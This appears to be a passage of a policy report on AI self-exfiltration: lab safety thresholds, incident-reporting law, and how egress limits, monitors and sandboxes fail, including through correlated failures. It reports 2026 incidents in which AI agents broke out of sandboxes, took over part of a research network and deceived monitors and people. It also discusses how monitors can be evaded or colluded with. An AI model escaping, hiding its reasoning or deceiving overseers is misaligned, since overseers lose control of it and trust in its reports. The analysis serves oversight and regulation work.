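| OpenAI | Ability to exfiltrate itself under prevailing security, among others (2023) | Ability to greatly speed up or fully automate AI research (2025) | Stronger security; at the higher level, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
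| Google DeepMind | Ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself (2024) | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control (2025) | Automated monitoring of written reasoning, as a first measure |

OpenAI's 2025 policy kept autonomous replication as a subject for further study, without a threshold that would require stronger measures. Research ability is in some ways a reasonable substitute for measuring the ability to escape, since a model that can do a researcher's job probably has many of the skills it would need. But a test of research ability might not measure hacking, which OpenAI's agents used to take control of part of the company's research network.

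Critics noticed a related change in Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version aimed to contain models, which included preventing their escape, but the test in the October 2024 version was whether the company was highly protected against attackers trying to steal the weights. One critic conceded that the original ASL-3 measures had not really addressed escape either. The revision also replaced a list of measures, such as limits on queries per set of credentials, with broader criteria such as threat modelling, monitoring and audits, but it was more specific about which attackers the company had to stop. The same critic later accepted that committing to particular measures in advance could waste resources, because nobody yet knew which would work best.

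The criticism applies more strongly to the policy than to Anthropic's practice, since the company's egress limits and risk reports do address self-exfiltration. However, a company can abandon a practice more easily than a commitment that the law requires it to keep.

### Whether a developer must report a stopped attempt

Suppose an agent doing ordinary work inside a company gets into the server that stores its weights and starts to copy them. An alarm goes off, and staff cut the connection before any data leaves the company.

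All three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. The first is unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so this would not apply even if the agent had got a complete copy out. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or injury, so both also require actual harm.

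The fourth is the only one that might cover the attempt. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that disguised the copying as a backup might meet this definition, but one that openly used a password it had found probably would not. The developer would also have to decide whether the attempt showed a material increase in the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that considered its model too weak to survive outside its systems could argue that the attempt showed no such increase. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, so attempts in a control evaluation would not count.

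New York's original version was much broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, its reportable events included unauthorised access to the weights and a model acting without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. A stopped exfiltration attempt would probably have qualified. The amendment replaced this definition with California's.

The EU's code comes closer to requiring a report. It defines self-exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, so an agent that reached the weights may have met the definition before any data left. A company that signed the code would then have five days after learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report. But this deadline applies to "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by their consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure.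 The Act's definition prevails if the code conflicts with it. A company could therefore argue that an attempt with no such consequences is not a serious incident, although the code's explicit mention of self-exfiltration would have little effect under that reading.

| How far the agent got | EU code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before it reached the weights | A near miss, with no reporting deadline of its own | Only if it used deception and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
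| Reached the weights, but no data left | Probably within 5 days, though the AI Act's definition leaves room for dispute | Same |
| Copied all the weights out, with nobody hurt | Same, with a stronger case for reporting | Same |
| Copied all the weights out, and someone was hurt as a result | Within 5 days at most | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two |

A regulator can still learn of a near miss indirectly. If the near miss seriously undermines a signatory's reasons for considering a model safe enough, the signatory has to update its report on the model and share the update with the EU's AI Office. In the US, companies might mention a stopped attempt in their quarterly summaries, but the laws do not explicitly require it.

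As a result, regulators will probably miss some of the most useful evidence. A failed escape would be a valuable warning, as Anthropic argued, but other developers would benefit only if they heard about it. The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so these rules don't penalize slow detection. Anthropic could take seven months to find the January break-in, and none of the deadlines would start until it did.

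The reports also differ in content. The state forms require little more than the date, a short description, and why the incident qualifies. The EU's code eventually requires the chain of events, an analysis of the causes, and any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. IST found that companies' disclosures in the summer of 2026 varied in how much detail they gave, and it asked what a standard form should look like. The EU's list would be a better starting point than the state forms, because other developers could use the information to check their own controls.

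### The research exemption and the Commission's inquiries

The summer's incidents are the first test of how far the EU's rules extend. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

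*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

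The companies' case is stronger for unreleased models than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The agents did reach real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to stay inside a sandbox.

The code's signatories agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. This commitment supports the Commission's view of what a careful developer should do, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

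A broad exemption would leave a large gap in coverage of self-exfiltration, because developers may test their newest and most capable models with the usual safeguards turned off. A model its developer never sells, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might stay outside the Act for as long as the developer uses it. California's law avoids this gap by explicitly covering development and internal use, but it still wouldn't require developers to report most escapes that hurt nobody.

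## How far these controls hold as models become more capable

The EU's code and the state laws leave developers to decide how strong their controls should be. Controls that are strong enough for a developer's current model may be too weak for its next one, because some of them rely on the model being unable to do something. Others rely on a physical quantity, such as the speed of a cable, which stays the same however capable the model is.

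### What each safeguard relies on

| Safeguard | What it depends on | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | The size of the weights, how far they compress, and how fast staff respond | A route without a limit, better compression or a slow response |
| Sealed enclave | Hardware limits, signed software and two-person approval | Approved software with a hidden flaw |
| Monitor weaker than the agent | A small gap in ability between the two | An attack that the monitor does not understand |
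| Monitor as capable as the agent | Different aims and different blind spots | Collusion, or a mistake that both models make |
| Sandbox | Correct configuration, and no flaw that the model can find | An open connection or an unknown flaw |
| Control evaluation | An attacker at least as strong as the model in use | An attacker that is too weak or holds back |
| Difficulty of running a copy elsewhere | Expensive chips, and hosts that notice intruders | Cheaper hardware, or a small model that is good enough |
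| Argument from limited capability | The model's inability to cause a catastrophe | Ordinary progress |

An egress limit weakens gradually as models get better at compressing weights, and staff can calculate by how much. OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes to start stopping its agents on 19 July 2026. If a thief could compress two terabytes of weights 16-fold, the limit would have to be below about 50 megabits a second to prevent a full copy from leaving in that time. If a better model could compress them 32-fold, the limit would have to fall to about 25 megabits a second. Alternatively, the developer could keep the old limit and halve its response time.

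Monitors can fail much more suddenly. If a new model finds a type of attack the monitor doesn't recognize, the monitor may miss every attack of that type, and the only symptom is a lack of flags, which looks the same as good behavior.

So far, sandboxes have failed more often through human decisions than through the models' skill. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, among the cases known in early August 2026, only the Hugging Face attack involved a model breaking out. In the others, people had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose. Better models make both problems worse because they find more flaws in the sandbox and are more likely to notice an open connection. But the developer gets a new model first and can use it to search for these flaws, provided the model reports what it finds.

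The argument from limited capability is the only one in the table that developers are working to weaken, because they are trying to build more capable models. miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, calls it the simplest type of safety argument, but one that becomes harder to sustain as models improve. METR relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes was well below what the model would have needed to replicate on its own. Limited capability was also METR's main reason for agreeing with the low rating in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Once a model becomes too capable for this argument, a developer can restore it only by going back to a weaker model, whereas it can repair a sandbox or lower an egress limit without doing so.

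### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only 0.1 per cent of attempts get past all three. If all their failures have the same cause, they miss the same 10 per cent, and the developer gains nothing by using three instead of one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do the same calculation for ten alignment techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

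Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. Let c be the share of attempts in which a common cause defeats every safeguard, and let m be the chance that any one safeguard misses in the remaining attempts. For n safeguards,

chance that all of them miss = c + (1 − c) × m^n

In the table, each safeguard still misses 10 per cent of attempts overall.

| Attempts in which one cause defeats everything | All three safeguards miss | All four miss |
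|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 20 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If a common cause defeats all three safeguards in one attempt out of 100, they fail together in about 1.1 per cent of attempts, about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely helps. One that fails for unrelated reasons would reduce the rate to about 0.2 per cent, even if it missed 20 per cent of attempts. This is a good reason to put an egress limit behind a set of monitors instead of adding another monitor. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the rest.

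Safeguards can also fail together without any single cause, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose one model writes code and another checks it. On the easier half of the tasks, the writer introduces a flaw 2 per cent of the time and the checker misses 2 per cent of flaws. On the harder half, both figures are 18 per cent. Each averages 10 per cent, so multiplication predicts that 1 per cent of tasks will end with an undetected flaw. The true figure is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or about 1.6 per cent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule:

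chance of an undetected flaw = average chance of a flaw × average chance of a miss + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. Ghanem expects it to be larger when the writer and the checker are from the same model family, because the checker will tend to treat the writer's typical mistakes as normal. He calls this a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured it across models that write, defend and attack the same software.

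*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes on exam questions and found that they became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct more often than those of a more accurate Llama model. A monitor from another developer may therefore be less independent than it seems. Exam answers are very different from transcripts of attacks, though, so the size of the effect on monitoring is uncertain.

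Safeguards can still be worth having when their failures are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million random tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. But a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is encouraging for accidental failures, but an attacker could look for inputs on which every version fails instead of choosing them at random.

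### Common causes in the cases

One shared machine can defeat several barriers. OpenAI's package server undermined the agents' isolation both from the internet and from each other. Anthropic's tests had a similar weakness, because one barrier had made its other precautions seem unnecessary, and an open connection removed that barrier.

A mistaken belief can also spread from one safeguard to another. Mythos 5 reasoned that its environment was simulated, which misled the monitor that read its reasoning. Human responders at OpenAI let the activity behind an alarm continue because they knew the alarm came from a hacking test.

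Several controls could fail together if a model wrote code for all of them, and this risk could grow as models become more capable. Claude already helps review changes to Anthropic's code, and models may write much of the software for future enclaves. If one model worked on the network settings, the sandbox and the monitor, it could introduce the same flaw into all three, deliberately or not. A limit built into hardware would be safer, but only if people could check the design without relying on that model.

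Training can weaken many monitors at once. Anthropic found that in a fraction of its training runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. That would make every monitor that relies on the reasoning less useful. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration mistakes and added technical measures to make it less likely to recur.

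A jump in capability is the most important common cause of failure here, and Dung and Mai include it among the conditions that could defeat several techniques. A new model might be better at finding flaws in a sandbox and at disguising its actions, and stronger than any attacker in earlier control evaluations. All of these safeguards would then weaken at once. A developer that had tested them only against the previous model would have no evidence of how they perform together against the new one.

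Other industries design their layers of defence to be independent. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) cites the US nuclear regulator, which defines layered defence as having layers that are both independent and redundant. For AI, *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers monitor the rate of uncorrelated failures. It then recommends that they list the possible sources of correlated failures and show that each is unlikely, though the list will only include sources that somebody has thought of.

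A control evaluation could help find weaknesses that safeguards share if staff ran every attack against every safeguard instead of stopping once one safeguard flags it. Suppose they try 1,000 attacks and each of three safeguards misses 100. If the safeguards are independent, about one attack should get past all three. If 20 do, the safeguards share a weakness, and staff have 20 examples to study.

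### The proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. They base this on a proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

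The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this for all cases. If a checker always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

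Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that a program called Harm always decides correctly whether running a given program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
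4. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
5. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, points out that engineers only need to understand particular programs. A program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved important properties of much larger ones. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its reasoning, so predicting its behavior would mean predicting arbitrary programs. CSER replies that developers could design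 an AI not to run arbitrary programs.

The proof also applies only to a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. A checker that flagged every program as harmful would never let a harmful one run, though it would be useless. Developers can accept some false alarms, and even some misses. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that in the best case the error rate could be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

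Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest designing systems that always stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so in principle a checker could examine the output for every possible input. This is impractical, because even a 1,000-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent that runs its model in a loop may never stop unless the developer limits the number of steps. More practically, Melo and colleagues also suggest checking each output before releasing it, but somebody still has to define which outputs are acceptable.

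An egress limit avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require anyone to predict behavior. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows what kinds of rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks the rule. The mechanism has to be able to recognize a violation from what has happened so far. A limit of ten gigabytes of outgoing data a day meets this condition, because a counter can add up the data and block anything above the total, however capable the sender is.

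Schneider's analysis also explains why limits on the amount of data sent do so little to protect small secrets. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a mechanism that monitors only one run cannot determine that. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as that a program may send nothing after reading a certain file. That rule would shut down an AI service, because its servers have to read the weights and then send text. Limiting the amount of data allows the service to run but makes copying the weights slow.

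Total containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, covers every kind of harm, whereas an egress limit covers only one way of causing one kind. A model could still use the text it is allowed to send to persuade someone to help it, or do damage inside the developer's network. The limit also depends on people correctly putting it in place on every route out. The egress limit leaves these problems unsolved, though the proof does not show that they are unsolvable.

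### Whether control can carry the load

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, is a leading advocate of using control to buy time. Advocates argue that companies will use powerful models before anyone can show that they are aligned, so the world needs protection in the meantime. Models near human level may be capable enough to help with alignment research but still weak enough to control. If so, control only has to work until that research produces something better. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem, but that he had become far less optimistic about how many of them companies would have the time or willingness to adopt.

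Others would rely more on security engineering. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that many established security practices apply directly to misbehaving agents, such as recording an agent's outside communications and limiting the data that can move between data centres. The SL5 Task Force takes this approach furthest with its sealed enclaves. These measures work regardless of the model's motives, and developers need many of them anyway to stop human thieves. Their main weakness is that a useful agent needs legitimate access, which a rogue internal deployment could misuse without sending the weights anywhere. Few people argue that security alone would be enough, and the Task Force wants containment partly to give alignment research more time.

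Jan Leike, who regards escape as probably irreversible, thinks developers must rely on alignment. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, he supports monitors as an extra layer that takes few resources, but doubts that developers can know how much safety they add, because that would require confidence that they had brought out the model's full ability to defeat the monitors. He is also unsure how well control will work on superhuman models. He advises developers not to "try to imprison a monster" but to build something people can trust. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth similarly doubts that methods that prevent early systems from scheming will still work on a superintelligence.

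The 2026 incidents support part of Leike's argument. Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring do not address why its models acted as they did. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Better training could therefore reduce how many attempts the safeguards have to stop.

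But the incidents also show that current alignment methods can't yet be relied on. Transformer points out that the models AISI tested deceived people despite alignment training. It quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at a US government centre, who wrote that "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent." Leike's remark that developers aren't yet facing much misalignment risk is hard to defend after the summer of 2026.

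Another response is to slow development until developers can show that they can contain their models. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws, come close to this position in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*. They warn that digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue. The strongest argument for slowing down is that it addresses a cause shared by many of the other failures. If each new model weakens the monitors, sandboxes and tests together, more time between models gives staff a chance to repair all three.

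Many people at AI companies want a way to slow down but doubt that any company can do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for an international framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. According to the petition, as quoted in Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. The signatories want the US government to help develop those tools, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. Anthropic has also said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible.

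### Where the views really differ

Nearly everyone in this debate would keep the egress limits and the monitors. Some of the disagreement comes from having different models in mind. Shlegeris could be right that control is feasible for today's models, and Wentworth that it would fail against a superintelligence. They would still disagree about how long the period between today's models and superintelligence will last, and whether research done in that period will help with what comes after. METR thinks that Anthropic's July 2026 models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, so the period may have started. None of the cases shows how long it will last or involves a model far beyond human ability.

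A second dispute concerns whether tests can show that a model is still controllable. Anthropic's context monitor caught nearly every attack written by models but almost none that used a METR employee's best strategy, which supports Leike's doubts. The result also suggests that developers can measure their safety margin by testing with stronger attackers. Confidence in control should depend heavily on whether tests of each new model still find that margin or find it shrinking.

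People also disagree about whether companies will do the work in time. Many of the failures in 2026 were ordinary, such as an open connection, a shared server and an alarm that staff did not act on. Security engineers find this encouraging because such failures have known remedies, but people who want development to slow down see it as a sign that companies are moving too fast to apply them. OpenAI's July repair supports the second view, since its agents were online again within about a day of the tests resuming. If similar failures become rare after the repairs of August and September, the case for relying on security engineering will be much stronger.

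Supporters of a slowdown still have to specify what evidence would show that a model is contained. A developer could show that a strengthened attacker fails to copy dummy weights, that the safeguards do not share a weakness, and that staff can stop an unannounced transfer in time at every site. This would be much better evidence than a written plan, but it would apply only to models no stronger than the attacker in the test. The developer would have to repeat the tests before using a more capable model, so the pace of development would depend partly on how quickly it could test and repair its controls.
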